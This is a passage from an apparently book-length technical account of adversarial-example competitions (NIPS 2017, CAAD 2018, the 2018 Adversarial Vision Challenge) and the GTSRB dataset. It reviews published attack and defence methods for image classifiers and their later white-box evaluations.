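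The surrogate combined eight networks, four ordinary and four adversarially trained. TSAIL took a weighted average of their logits (the raw class scores a network computes before turning them into probabilities) and attacked the result as if it were one network. A perturbation that fools all eight networks at once is more likely to exploit a weakness that other networks share.

This did not work for targeted attacks. TSAIL saw no transfer, so it ran 20 or 40 steps against a few popular public networks and hoped that defenders had built on them. Many had, so the contest was less of a black-box test than its rules imply, and the winning score of 40.2% partly measures how often defenders reused the same networks.

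Other teams tried different ways to make their perturbations transfer to other networks. Huang warped the image slightly at random before computing each gradient and averaged the results, so that the perturbation did not depend on exact pixel positions. On two adversarially trained networks left out of his surrogate, his attack succeeded on 58% and 63% of images at an epsilon of 16.

The fourth-placed team, iwiwi, trained a network to produce a perturbation directly from the image and the gradient of a strong public defence, instead of computing it step by step. The resulting images lost their fine texture and gained a pattern of interlocking shapes, and classifiers tended to label them "jigsaw puzzle". The attack came first in an outside analysis of the 2017 results that, like Google's PageRank, gave more weight to success against strong opponents. In the later test by Xie and colleagues,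 it was one of the two attacks most effective against TSAIL's defence.

### The denoiser and its rivals

TSAIL's defence was a denoiser, a second network that processes the image before it reaches the classifier. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) report in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* that they first trained a denoiser to restore the pixels of the clean image. It removed much of the perturbation, but against attacks computed on the classifier at an epsilon of 16, accuracy was 13.8% with the denoiser and 14.4% without it. The small perturbation that remained grew from layer to layer, and by the top of the classifier it was nearly as large as it would have been without the denoiser.

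Their solution was to stop comparing pixels and to compare what the classifier computes from them. If $x$ is the clean image, $\hat{x}$ the denoised one and $f_l$ the values at a layer near the top of the classifier, the loss is

$$L = \|f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\|_1$$

Training then repeats four steps:

1. Attack a clean image to obtain an adversarial one.
2. Have the denoiser predict the perturbation, and subtract the prediction from the adversarial image.
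3. Run the clean and the denoised image through the classifier and compare the values at the chosen layer.
4. Adjust the denoiser's weights to reduce the difference, leaving the classifier as it is.

In the same test, accuracy rose to 67.4%, and clean accuracy fell only from 76.7% to 76.1%. The name "denoiser" is misleading, because Liao and colleagues found that the images it produced had more pixel-level noise than the adversarial images it received. It removed some of the adversarial perturbation but also added a perturbation of its own that pushed the classifier back towards the right answer.

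The contest entry averaged the outputs of four classifiers. Each had its own denoiser, which the team had trained on 14 kinds of attack.

The runner-up, iyswim, needed no training. It placed two random operations in front of a public, adversarially trained network:

1. Enlarge the image from 299 pixels square to a random size between 310 and 330.
2. Place it at a random position on a black background 331 pixels square.
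3. Mirror the image half of the time.
4. Classify 30 such versions and average the predictions.

Size and position alone allow almost 3,800 combinations. The organisers' baseline was the same network without the random steps. Adding these steps raised average accuracy from 77.3% to 92.4% and worst-case accuracy from 1.9% to 25.2%.

The fourth-place defence, which Yerkebulan Berdibekov entered as erko, was simpler still. It smoothed each image with a median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the median of a small neighbourhood, and passed the result to a set of adversarially trained networks. In his own tests, an attack computed on nine networks, including all four in one such set, made that set misclassify 99% of images without the filter and 43% with it.

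All three defences probably succeeded because attackers had fitted their perturbations to networks without the extra step. Slightly changing the input before it reaches the classifier can be enough to make such perturbations fail. If this explanation is right, the protection will disappear once an attacker includes the extra step when computing the perturbations.

### White-box tests of the defences

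Liao and colleagues reported strong results against "white-box" attacks, but they computed those attacks on the classifier without its denoiser. They acknowledged in a footnote that such attacks are usually called "oblivious", meaning that the attacker is unaware of the defence.

Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran the missing white-box test. A denoiser is an ordinary network with usable gradients, so they treated the denoiser and classifier as a single network and attacked it with standard PGD. At an epsilon of 4 out of 255, accuracy fell to 0%, and targeted attacks succeeded every time. Uesato and colleagues had used the same approach at an epsilon of 2, half the smallest limit in the contest, and reduced accuracy from 75% to 0%.

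Randomisation takes a little more work to defeat, because it masks the gradient. The iyswim team had tested its method against an attack that averaged over 21 fixed patterns, and dismissed averaging over many more as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues drew new random patterns at every step and averaged the gradients over those, which was enough to point the attack in the right direction without enumerating all the combinations. At an epsilon of about 8 out of 255, accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials. Uesato and colleagues cut accuracy from 36% to about 1% at an epsilon of 2.

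These tests of randomisation did not use the exact contest entry, which added the random steps to an adversarially trained network. Uesato and colleagues tested each defensive idea separately to find out what it contributed by itself.

Researchers disagree about whether these results matter for a contest that never claimed to be white-box. Liao and colleagues argue that white-box attacks are less likely in practice, so defences against black-box attacks are more desirable. Uesato and colleagues credit the contest with driving significant progress against attackers who are unaware of the defence. Athalye and Carlini reply that such attackers are too weak to be worth defending against, because any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place. They add that even under black-box rules, an attacker may know the type of defence and lack only its exact parameters.

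The disagreement is partly about which attacker to expect, and no experiment can settle that. But a second contest soon provided evidence about how long protection against uninformed attackers lasts.

### The 2018 rerun

In 2018, the hacking contest GeekPwn organised the Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD). It kept the NIPS competition's three tracks and ban on queries. Entrants could start from the best methods of 2017 because the NIPS rules had required teams to publish their code.

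Epsilon was now fixed at 32 out of 255, twice the previous maximum, and programs had 1,000 seconds for 1,000 images, or one second each instead of five, on a faster processor. Sharma and colleagues, who won both attack tracks, resubmitted the 2017 momentum attack in a practice round, using seven steps instead of ten to save time, and it came seventh.

For the untargeted track, they switched to iwiwi's approach of using a trained network to produce the perturbation. The slow computation happens during training, so the time limit hardly affects this method. Their network was trained to make perturbations of size 16, and they doubled its output. Dong, Zhang and Yu also used trained networks to take second and third place, as they report in another paper titled *CAAD 2018* (2018). When they attacked a single surrogate at an epsilon of 16, their better network made seven other models misclassify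 90% of images on average, compared with 31% for the momentum attack.

In the targeted track, Sharma and colleagues made two changes to the momentum attack. They blurred the gradient before each step, which spreads the perturbation over neighbouring pixels, and they randomly resized and padded the image, as the 2017 runner-up had done for defence. The table gives their success rates on the development images against the two best defences of 2017.

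| Attack | TSAIL's denoiser | iyswim's randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, momentum, 7 steps | 69.9% | 71.5% |
| Untargeted, trained network | 100% | 99.9% |
| Targeted, momentum, 10 steps | 0% | 0.05% |
| Targeted, with blurring and random resizing | 62.0% | 58.4% |

TSAIL had found that targeted attacks did not transfer, but a year later they transferred more than half of the time. Sharma and colleagues call the effect of blurring surprising and not well understood. The larger epsilon helped the attacks, as did both defences' use of networks that were also among the surrogates. But the attackers had no query access and did not compute gradients through the denoiser, and a defence that had averaged 95.3% in 2017 still failed on every image.

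CAAD also changed how it scored defences. An image now counted as correct only if the defence classified every attacker's version of it correctly:

$$S_{2018}(d) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\ \min_{a \in A}\big[d(a(I_k)) = y_k\big]$$

The score was the worst case per image, which the 2017 organisers had not computed. The winning defence classified 50.6% of the images correctly against all 48 attacks, and the runner-up 40.8%. According to Xie and colleagues, whose method won, every other team scored below 10%.

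The third-placed defence, from Sharma and colleagues, kept only the two most significant bits of each pixel value and added random noise. Their own attack caused many classifiers to label images "jigsaw puzzle", so they made the defence output its second-ranked label whenever "jigsaw puzzle" ranked first. In their tests, this change raised the defence's accuracy against that attack from 23.8% to 42.0%, but it could not help against attacks that did not push classifiers towards that label.

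Cihang Xie, who had led the iyswim team in 2017, took a different route this time. Xie and colleagues noticed that a faint perturbation produces strong, scattered activity in the middle layers of a network, in parts of the image where there is nothing relevant to detect. They inserted blocks that smooth these internal features. If $x_i$ is the feature at position $i$, the block computes a weighted average over all positions $j$:

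$$y_i = \frac{1}{C(x)}\sum_{j} f(x_i, x_j)\, x_j$$

The weight $f$ is larger for positions with similar features, and $C(x)$ rescales the sum. The weighted sum tends to average out isolated noise but preserves patterns that recur across the image. The block then passes the result through a small trainable layer and adds it to the original features, so the network can learn how much smoothing to use.

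They trained the whole network adversarially with 30 steps of PGD per batch, which took about 52 hours on 128 graphics processors for a version without the smoothing blocks. Judging by their comparisons, most of the robustness came from adversarial training. Against the five best attacks of 2017 at an epsilon of 32, where TSAIL's defence had scored 0.04%, the adversarially trained network scored 43.1% without any smoothing and 49.5% with a smoothing block after every unit. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on clean images, to 65.3% for a version with four blocks, compared with 79.1% for the same design after ordinary training.

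Unlike the 2017 winner, this defence also kept much of its accuracy in white-box tests. With an epsilon of 16 and a random target label for each image, the winning network classified 56.0% of images correctly after ten steps of PGD and 40.4% after 100. *A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method for Probabilistic Adversarial Attack and Learning* (2020) later tested the published networks with a stronger attack, which produced the target label on 36.4% of images after 100 steps, compared with 31.6% for PGD. Both tests used targeted attacks, which are easier to resist than untargeted ones. But Athalye and Carlini's attack on the 2017 denoiser was also targeted, and it produced the target label every time with a quarter of that epsilon.

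## The Adversarial Vision Challenge of 2018

In the 2017 contest, attackers got no feedback from the defences they faced. The Adversarial Vision Challenge, held for the same conference a year later, let them send the model up to 1,000 trial images for each image they attacked and see the label it returned for each trial. They saw no confidence scores or gradients, so every attack had to be decision-based, rely on surrogate models, or combine the two.

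Three of the organisers, Wieland Brendel, Jonas Rauber and Matthias Bethge, had been running the Robust Vision Benchmark since August 2017. It tests each submitted model against many attacks, some also submitted by the public, and gives the attacks access to confidence scores and gradients. Brendel and colleagues thought this useful for measuring robustness but unrealistic as a security scenario. They placed the new contest between the benchmark and the 2017 competition. Label-only access also makes it harder for a defence to appear robust merely by masking its gradients, because the attacks don't use those gradients.

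### Rules

The contest used Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 100,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes. Full ImageNet would have required more computing power than many teams had, and CIFAR-10 images are so small that people often find them hard to recognise. Entrants trained their models on Tiny ImageNet, but the organisers collected the test images themselves. They released 500 for development and kept another 500 secret for the final evaluation.

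The challenge had separate tracks for robust models, untargeted attacks and targeted attacks. Attacks had to find the smallest perturbation they could, measured by L2 distance, that made the model return a wrong label or, in the targeted track, a specified label. The rules set no fixed limit (epsilon) on the perturbation's size.

Models had to be deterministic, always returning the same label for the same image. This excluded the method that had come second in 2017, which resized the image randomly at every query. Designers could still use noise if they fixed it in advance, as the organisers did in one of their baseline models. Models also had to be stateless, meaning earlier queries could not affect their answers. Otherwise a model could have memorised the clean image at the start of an attack and given the same label to everything that resembled it. This rule made the contest easier to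 score, but it also prohibited a defence available to a real online service, which could block a customer who sends hundreds of nearly identical pictures.

Each model had 40 milliseconds to classify an image, and each attack had 900 seconds for a batch of ten images. If a model returned an error instead of a label, the attack counted as successful.

Running everything against everything would have been expensive. For 100 models, 100 attacks, 200 images and 1,000 queries per image, the organisers calculated

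$$100 \times 100 \times 200 \times 1{,}000 = 2 \times 10^9 \text{ queries}$$

At 40 milliseconds each, that would take about 925 days on one graphics processor. They cut this to at most 82 days by eliminating entries in rounds. They first tested every model against every attack on ten images, then kept the better half of each for a round with 20 images, and continued halving until ten models and ten attacks remained. They tested only these on the full set. In this example, the first round takes about 46 days. Ten images give a very rough ranking, but an entry only had to finish in the better half to advance.

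Entrants could submit up to five times a day in each track. Between the large evaluations, the organisers scored every new entry on 200 validation images against the current top five opponents. They updated the top five twice during the contest so that attackers and defenders could adapt to each other's best entries. The final evaluation started afresh with all entries.

### Scores

Let $S$ be the set of test images, $A_5$ the five best untargeted attacks and $M_5$ the five best models. Write $\hat{s}_a(m)$ for the altered version of image $s$ that attack $a$ finds against model $m$. The scores were

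$$\text{ModelScore}(m) = \operatorname*{median}_{s \in S}\; \min_{a \in A_5} \|\hat{s}_a(m) - s\|_2$$

$$\text{AttackScore}(a) = \operatorname*{median}_{s \in S,\; m \in M_5} \|\hat{s}_a(m) - s\|_2$$

A high score was good for a model but bad for an attack. For each image, the model score used the minimum distance across attacks, which came from the most damaging one. An attack that failed on an image received the distance from that image to a uniform grey one. The distance was zero if the model misclassified the clean image, according to AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)*, the contest's web page for defenders.

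The table works through an invented case with five images and two attacks.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, attack P | 0 | 0 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 3.4 | | |
| Model A, attack Q | 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.0 | | |
| Model A, smaller of the two | 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Model B, smaller of the two | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.72 |

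Model A misclassifies two of the five images without any attack, but it still ranks above model B, which withstands every perturbation smaller than 1.5, because the score is a median. Ranking by the mean would reverse their order. With 500 test images, the median could be high even if as many as 249 images had a distance of zero.

A model that misclassified more than half of the clean images scored zero, however well it resisted attacks on the rest. This was a serious constraint, since adversarial training lowers clean accuracy and Tiny ImageNet is already hard to classify. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained a network from scratch only on adversarial examples, and its clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was 41.2%. It would have scored zero in the challenge if its accuracy on the contest's images had been similar.

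Using the median also meant that an attack could fail on every image against two of the five best models and still score well, because those failures made up only 40% of its distances. This suited transfer attacks, which tend either to work at once or not at all.

### Entrants and winners

The contest drew well over 3,000 submissions. The robust model track had 352 participants, the untargeted attack track 96 and the targeted attack track 63. Two teams took six of the nine top places.

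| Place | Robust models | Untargeted attacks | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Petuum-CMU | JeromeR | Petuum-CMU |
| 2 | Wilson | csy530216 | ttbrunner |
| 3 | JeromeR | Petuum-CMU | JeromeR |

Two of the three leading defenders, Petuum-CMU and JeromeR, were also leading attackers. Both used their own robust networks as surrogate models, so work on their defences directly improved their attacks.

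*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) describes the method behind Petuum-CMU's winning model and reports that the model beat the runner-up by 11.41% in mean L2 distance. The official score was a median, so the lead by that measure may have been larger or smaller.

The leaderboard on AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)* lists scores from 1.600 in first place to 2.293 in fifth. A Tiny ImageNet picture has 12,288 colour values. If those values range from 0 to 1, an L2 distance of 1.6 spread evenly over them changes each by about 0.014, or less than 4 steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

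### Adversarial logit pairing, the organisers' baseline

The organisers supplied three models for entrants to beat or build on: an ordinary ResNet-18, a ResNet-18 with fixed noise, and a ResNet-50 trained with adversarial logit pairing. ResNets are a standard family of image classifiers, and the number in each name is the number of layers.

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, had introduced that training method a few months earlier. Kurakin was also one of the contest's organisers. Ordinary adversarial training tells a network that a clean image and its altered copy have the same label. It doesn't tell the network that the two are more alike than two different pictures of the same class. Logit pairing adds a penalty for any difference between the logits, the raw class scores, of the clean image $x_i$ and the altered image $\tilde{x}_i$:

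$$J(\theta) + \lambda \,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} D\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, f_\theta(\tilde{x}_i)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the usual adversarial training loss on a batch of $m$ images, $f_\theta$ gives the logits, $D$ measures the difference between them, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty.

Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy for their defence on full ImageNet under targeted white-box attacks with an epsilon of 16 out of 255. In the same test, adversarial training on a mixture of clean and altered images reached 3.9%, and the best earlier defence reached 1.5%. Their attacks took at most ten steps.

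The original evaluation of adversarial logit pairing used too few attack steps. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran PGD on the released ImageNet model for up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the model returned the attacker's chosen label 98.6% of the time. They also plotted the loss around individual images and found that the surface was sometimes bumpier than that of an undefended network, so attacks needed more steps but still succeeded. The defence's inventors accepted the result for the released model, but said in private correspondence that the published figures came from other, unreleased models.

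Mosbach and colleagues then tested a second released model, a ResNet-50 that the inventors had adapted to Tiny ImageNet. It matches the contest's baseline in architecture, training method and dataset, although neither group says that the two are the same network. Again at an epsilon of 16, its accuracy fell as the attack grew more thorough:

| PGD attack, random target label | Accuracy |
|---|---|
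| 10 steps, one start | 31.8% |
| 400 steps with a larger step size, one start | 10.0% |
| The same, best of 100 random starts | 3.6% |

Logit pairing improved robustness somewhat. Added to full adversarial training with targeted examples, it raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 16.3% to 16.5% but lowered clean accuracy by about four points. When half of the training images were clean, the gain was larger, from 9.4% to 13.5%. Still, most of the robustness originally reported was due to weak testing, so a contest entry could beat this baseline without being very robust.

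The same networks made good surrogates for transfer attacks, however, so a network can evidently help an attacker without being robust itself. Kannan and colleagues used a logit-paired model to compute transfer attacks that cut the accuracy of the strongest black-box ImageNet defence of the time from 66.6% to 47.1%. At least two of the leading attack teams in the contest used the logit-paired baseline in this way.

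### TRADES

The winning defence also compares a network's outputs on clean and altered images, but it derives the comparison from an analysis of how errors arise. Zhang and colleagues split a model's errors under attack into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of clean images that the model misclassifies. The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of clean images that the model classifies correctly but that lie within epsilon of a decision boundary, close enough for an attacker to change the model's answer.

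Reducing one part can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches every time the number grows by epsilon. A classifier that has learned this pattern perfectly makes no natural errors, but every point lies within epsilon of a switch, so its error under attack is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, and attacks cannot raise its error.

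Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each kind of error:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\, L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x')\big) \Big]$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second finds the allowed perturbation that changes the network's output the most, and penalises that change. In each round of training, the program

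1. adds a tiny amount of random noise to each clean image,
2. takes several PGD steps that increase the difference between the outputs on the clean and the altered image, and
3. updates the weights to reduce both terms together.

The noise is necessary because the difference is at its smallest when the two images are identical, and the gradient there is zero.

Ordinary adversarial training perturbs an image to move the network's output away from the correct label, whereas TRADES moves it away from the network's current prediction for the original image. The second term of the TRADES loss therefore doesn't need a label, so it can also be used with unlabelled images. Logit pairing penalises a similar difference, but it computes its adversarial examples against a label, so they are not the ones that maximise the penalty.

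The factor $1/\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two goals. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different values of this factor and attacked each network with 20 steps of PGD at an epsilon of 0.031, about 8/255.

| $1/\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
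| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Early gains in robustness reduce clean accuracy less than later ones. Between 0.1 and 0.4, robust accuracy rises by 15 points while clean accuracy falls by about three. Between 2 and 5, clean accuracy falls by more than a point for each point of robust accuracy gained. On MNIST there is almost no trade-off, and clean accuracy stays above 99% throughout.

With a larger network and a factor of 6, TRADES reached 56.6% on CIFAR-10 in the same kind of test, compared with 47.0% for the network of Mądry's group. Its clean accuracy was lower, at 84.9% compared with 87.3%. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 1,000 reduced its accuracy under attack by only 0.2 points, whereas the accuracy of logit pairing collapsed under longer attacks. Many later entries on the RobustBench leaderboard use some version of TRADES.

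The contest heavily penalized errors on clean images, which suited a method with an adjustable trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. The Petuum-CMU team's entry combined three ResNets with 18, 50 and 152 layers by taking a weighted sum of their logits, with half the weight on the largest network.

The runner-up team, Wilson, also combined three networks, mainly to recover accuracy on clean images. It trained on white-box adversarial examples and examples transferred from other networks. It stopped each transfer attack as soon as the image fooled a network that had already undergone white-box adversarial training, so every training image received a perturbation about as strong as necessary. The team found no benefit from transferred examples without this early stop.

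### Decoupled Direction and Norm

The JeromeR team, Jérôme Rony and Luiz Gustavo Hafemann of ÉTS Montreal, built both its attacks and its defence on a new white-box method. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) presents the method, which is meant to quickly find the smallest perturbation that fools a network. PGD instead searches for the worst perturbation within a fixed limit.

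The standard tool for finding small L2 perturbations was an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. It minimises the squared size of the perturbation plus a constant $C$ times a term that is large while the network still classifies the image correctly. If $C$ is too small, the attack fails, and if it is too large, the perturbation is bigger than necessary. The best value varies between images, and on MNIST it ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$. The attack therefore has to search for it, taking up to 10,000 steps for each value it tries.

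Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN) has no such constant. It handles the direction of the perturbation and its length separately:

1. Start from the clean image, with a trial length $\epsilon_0$ of 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image and take a step of fixed size along it. This updates the direction.
3. If the current image already fools the network, shorten the trial length by a factor of $1-\gamma$. If it doesn't, lengthen it by a factor of $1+\gamma$.
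4. Rescale the perturbation $\delta_k$ to exactly that length, and clip the pixel values to the valid range:

$$\tilde{x}_k = x + \epsilon_k \frac{\delta_k}{\|\delta_k\|_2}$$

5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end return the smallest perturbation that worked.

Rony and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.05. When the image is close to the boundary, the attack alternates between success and failure, so the length changes by a factor of only $0.95 \times 1.05 = 0.9975$ over two steps, which makes the search finer there.

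Against an undefended ImageNet network, DDN with 100 steps took just under ten minutes to attack 1,000 images and found perturbations with a mean length of 0.38. The Carlini–Wagner attack took more than 35 hours and produced longer perturbations, averaging 0.47. DDN failed on 0.4% of the images with 100 steps and on none with 300. On MNIST, the Carlini–Wagner attack was better by less than 5%, but needed more than 500 times as many gradient computations.

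That speed makes the attack usable inside a training loop. DDN training replaces each image with the closest adversarial example the attack finds, scaling down the perturbation if it exceeds a maximum size. The network learns to move its decision boundary away from the data where the two are closest. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way kept 67.6% accuracy under L2 perturbations of up to 0.5, compared with 56.1% for the network of Mądry's group. The comparison favours DDN, because Mądry's group had trained its network to resist L-infinity perturbations.

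Rony and colleagues also used only gradient-based attacks for these measurements, which can overstate robustness. They found 67.3% accuracy for the MNIST network of Mądry's group at an L2 distance of 1.5. Schott and colleagues, who included decision-based attacks in their tests of a released network from that group, had found 35%. These experiments don't show how far a decision-based attack would have lowered the DDN-trained network's 87.2% in the same test. The contest was a fairer test of the method in this respect, because all opponents worked from labels. The team's entry finished third. It was a single large network, already trained on full ImageNet, which the team trained for nine more passes using DDN with a maximum length of 2.

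### Surrogates with a search for the boundary

A transfer attack without queries has to guess how large a perturbation the target will need. With queries, an attacker can take the direction from a surrogate and measure the length on the target itself. JeromeR's winning untargeted attack did this systematically:

1. Run DDN and a one-step gradient attack on each surrogate model, and keep only the direction of each resulting perturbation.
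2. Add a small perturbation in that direction to the clean image and query the target. Increase the length exponentially until the label changes.
3. Find the exact crossing point by binary search, repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.
4. Keep the shortest successful perturbation over all directions.
5. Spend the remaining queries on refining it with the Boundary Attack, a random search.

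If the label is correct at a length of 2 and wrong at 4, a query at 3 shows which half contains the boundary, and five more queries locate it to within about 0.03. The team used two attacks on each of eleven surrogates, which gives 22 directions. Even an equal split would leave about 45 queries for each direction, more than such a search needs.

The choice of surrogates mattered a lot. In one example the team plotted, following the gradient of an adversarially trained surrogate reached the target's decision boundary at a much shorter distance than following the gradient of an ordinarily trained one. Six of the eleven surrogates had some form of adversarial training.

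Petuum-CMU's attacks were similar but simpler. The team trained surrogate models with TRADES, ran three gradient attacks on them, and kept the smallest perturbation that fooled the target model. It placed third in the untargeted track with a single ResNet-34 and won the targeted track with two networks whose logits it averaged. In the targeted track, JeromeR's method often found no adversarial image and returned a training image of the target class instead.

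These results do not fit well with the contest's stated purpose. Brendel and colleagues wanted to encourage attacks that need only the model's decisions, and they believed that adversarial training on an ensemble could already stop transfer attacks. *Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) reports that most of the best models used variations of that defence, but most of the winning attacks were transfer attacks computed on adversarially trained networks. With only 1,000 queries, a good surrogate model was more useful than a good random search.

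### Random walks along the boundary

The second-placed teams in both attack tracks did rely on random search, but they gave it a better start and better guesses. Both adapted the Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge had published earlier. It works backwards compared with most attacks. It begins with an image that the model already labels as the attacker wishes, such as a photograph of the target class, and gradually makes it resemble the original:

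1. Blend the starting image towards the original until it lies just on the wrong side of the decision boundary.
2. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the distance to the original the same.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original.
4. If that image also has a wrong label, continue from there. Otherwise go back and try another random direction.

The attack needs only the model's predicted labels, and with enough queries it finds perturbations about as small as those of white-box attacks. It typically needs hundreds of thousands of queries, because most random directions in the 12,288-dimensional input space do not lead to a smaller perturbation.

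Shuyu Cheng and Yinpeng Dong, who entered as csy530216, used an evolutionary attack that searches 300 values instead of 12,288. It draws a random pattern of 10 by 10 pixels, enlarges it smoothly to 40 by 40, and surrounds it with zeros to fill the frame. The method assumes that smooth changes to the main object work better than fine noise or changes to the background.

The attack also learns from its successes. It draws each value $z_i$ of the small pattern from a normal distribution with its own variance $C_{ii}$, and after every successful step it updates

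$$p \leftarrow (1-c)\,p + \sqrt{c(2-c)}\;\frac{z}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad C_{ii} \leftarrow (1-c')\,C_{ii} + c'\,p_i^2$$

The vector $p$ records the directions of successful steps, giving older steps less weight, $\sigma$ is the step size, and $c$ and $c'$ are constants, set to 0.01 and 0.001 in the contest. If successful steps keep changing one part of the pattern in the same direction, the variance of that part grows and later guesses vary it more. The step towards the original grows when more than one in five recent attempts succeed and shrinks when fewer do. The attack started from an image transferred from the logit-paired baseline.

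Thomas Brunner and Frederik Diehl, who entered as ttbrunner and came second in the targeted track, still searched at full image size but made some directions more likely to be tried than others. Their biased Boundary Attack draws its sideways steps from Perlin noise, a computer graphics technique that produces smooth, cloudy patterns. Brunner and Diehl had noticed that the leading defences of 2017 all removed fine detail, so coarse patterns should survive better.

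They then tilted each random step towards the gradient of a surrogate model. Let $\eta$ be the random direction and $\eta_{PG}$ the part of the surrogate's gradient that points sideways, with both scaled to length 1. The attack steps along

$$\eta_{\text{biased}} = (1-w)\,\eta + w\,\eta_{PG}$$

The attack is a pure random search at $w = 0$ and follows the surrogate completely at $w = 1$. The team used $w = 0.5$. If the surrogate is misleading, the random part still makes progress, whereas an ordinary transfer attack would fail.

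Brunner and colleagues measured what each change contributed, using the contest's five best models and 1,000 queries per image.

| Attack | Median L2 distance |
|---|---|
| Targeted, plain Boundary Attack | 20.2 |
| Targeted, with Perlin noise | 15.1 |
| Targeted, with Perlin noise and surrogate gradients | 9.5 |
| Untargeted, random guessing with ordinary noise | 11.15 |
| Untargeted, random guessing with Perlin noise | 4.28 |

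The last two rows come from a very simple attack that adds random patterns of a given size to the image and reduces the size each time one succeeds. The team intended it as a dummy entry, but with Perlin noise it was good enough for the top ten of the untargeted track. Either the entries below the leaders were weak, or adversarially trained models are much more vulnerable to coarse patterns than to fine ones. The fall from 11.15 to 4.28 on the best models in the contest supports the second explanation.

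The team used two of the organisers' baselines as surrogates. Surrogate gradients helped much less on full ImageNet, where Brunner and colleagues used an undefended surrogate. Within 15,000 queries, the plain Boundary Attack produced a targeted adversarial example below a set L2 distance for 33% of images. Adding only surrogate gradients raised this to 38%, while adding only Perlin noise raised it to 57%. Success reached 85% with both of these and a third bias that concentrates changes where the current image differs most from the original. An ordinary PGD transfer attack from the same surrogate succeeded for 9%.

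They also tried the method on Google's commercial image-labelling service, whose full list of labels they did not know. After 346 queries, the service labelled a picture of a person as a bear. The perturbation was visible, but the picture still plainly showed a person.

### Tests after the contest

After the final, Brendel and colleagues compared the three winning defences with two of their baselines, the ordinary ResNet-18 and the logit-paired ResNet-50. They ran three sets of attacks against all five models: the baseline attacks from the start of the contest, the five winning untargeted attacks, and four gradient-based attacks with white-box access.

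Both sets of black-box attacks needed substantially larger perturbations to fool the winning defences than to fool the baselines. Under white-box attacks, the winning defences outperformed the baselines only to what the organisers call "a small extent". Much of the improvement therefore depended on the attacker lacking access to the model's internals. The white-box attacks were general-purpose and not adapted to the individual defences, so even the small remaining gain may be an overestimate.

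The attacks improved more convincingly. With 1,000 queries per image, the five winning attacks came much closer to matching the white-box attacks than the baseline attacks had. The organisers concluded that hiding a model's internals and limiting queries do not make a deployed system safe.

In the example pictures, the smallest untargeted perturbations against the winning defences were hard to see on a parking meter but clearly visible on a lighthouse and a bus, though too weak to mislead a person. Targeted perturbations were much larger and contained recognisable pieces of the target class, such as dog faces and parts of a pizza.

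## The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark

Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the University of Copenhagen built the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) in 2010 and 2011 to measure how accurately a computer can identify the traffic sign in an ordinary photograph. The organisers of the 2017 and 2018 contests set rules for attackers before anyone entered, but GTSRB has no such rules. Robustness researchers started using it later, and each group set its own.

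### From video to 43 classes

Groups working on sign recognition had mostly tested their systems on private image collections, so nobody could compare the results. To make a public collection, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues recorded about 10 hours of video while driving in Germany in daylight and labelled 144,769 images of 2,416 physical signs in 70 classes (*Man vs. Computer*, 2012).

Many of these images were nearly identical. The camera took 25 frames a second, so a car moving slowly towards a stop sign could collect 250 pictures of it, while a sign on a fast road might appear in only five. The group calls the pictures of one physical sign a track. It discarded tracks with fewer than 30 images, then classes with fewer than nine tracks, and took 30 evenly spaced images from each track that remained. This left 1,728 tracks in 43 classes, for a total of 51,840 images.

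Thirty pictures of the same sign still vary a good deal because a distant sign is small and low-resolution, motion often blurs a near one, and the light changes as the car approaches. The signs range from 15 by 15 to 222 by 193 pixels. About a third of them are speed limit signs.

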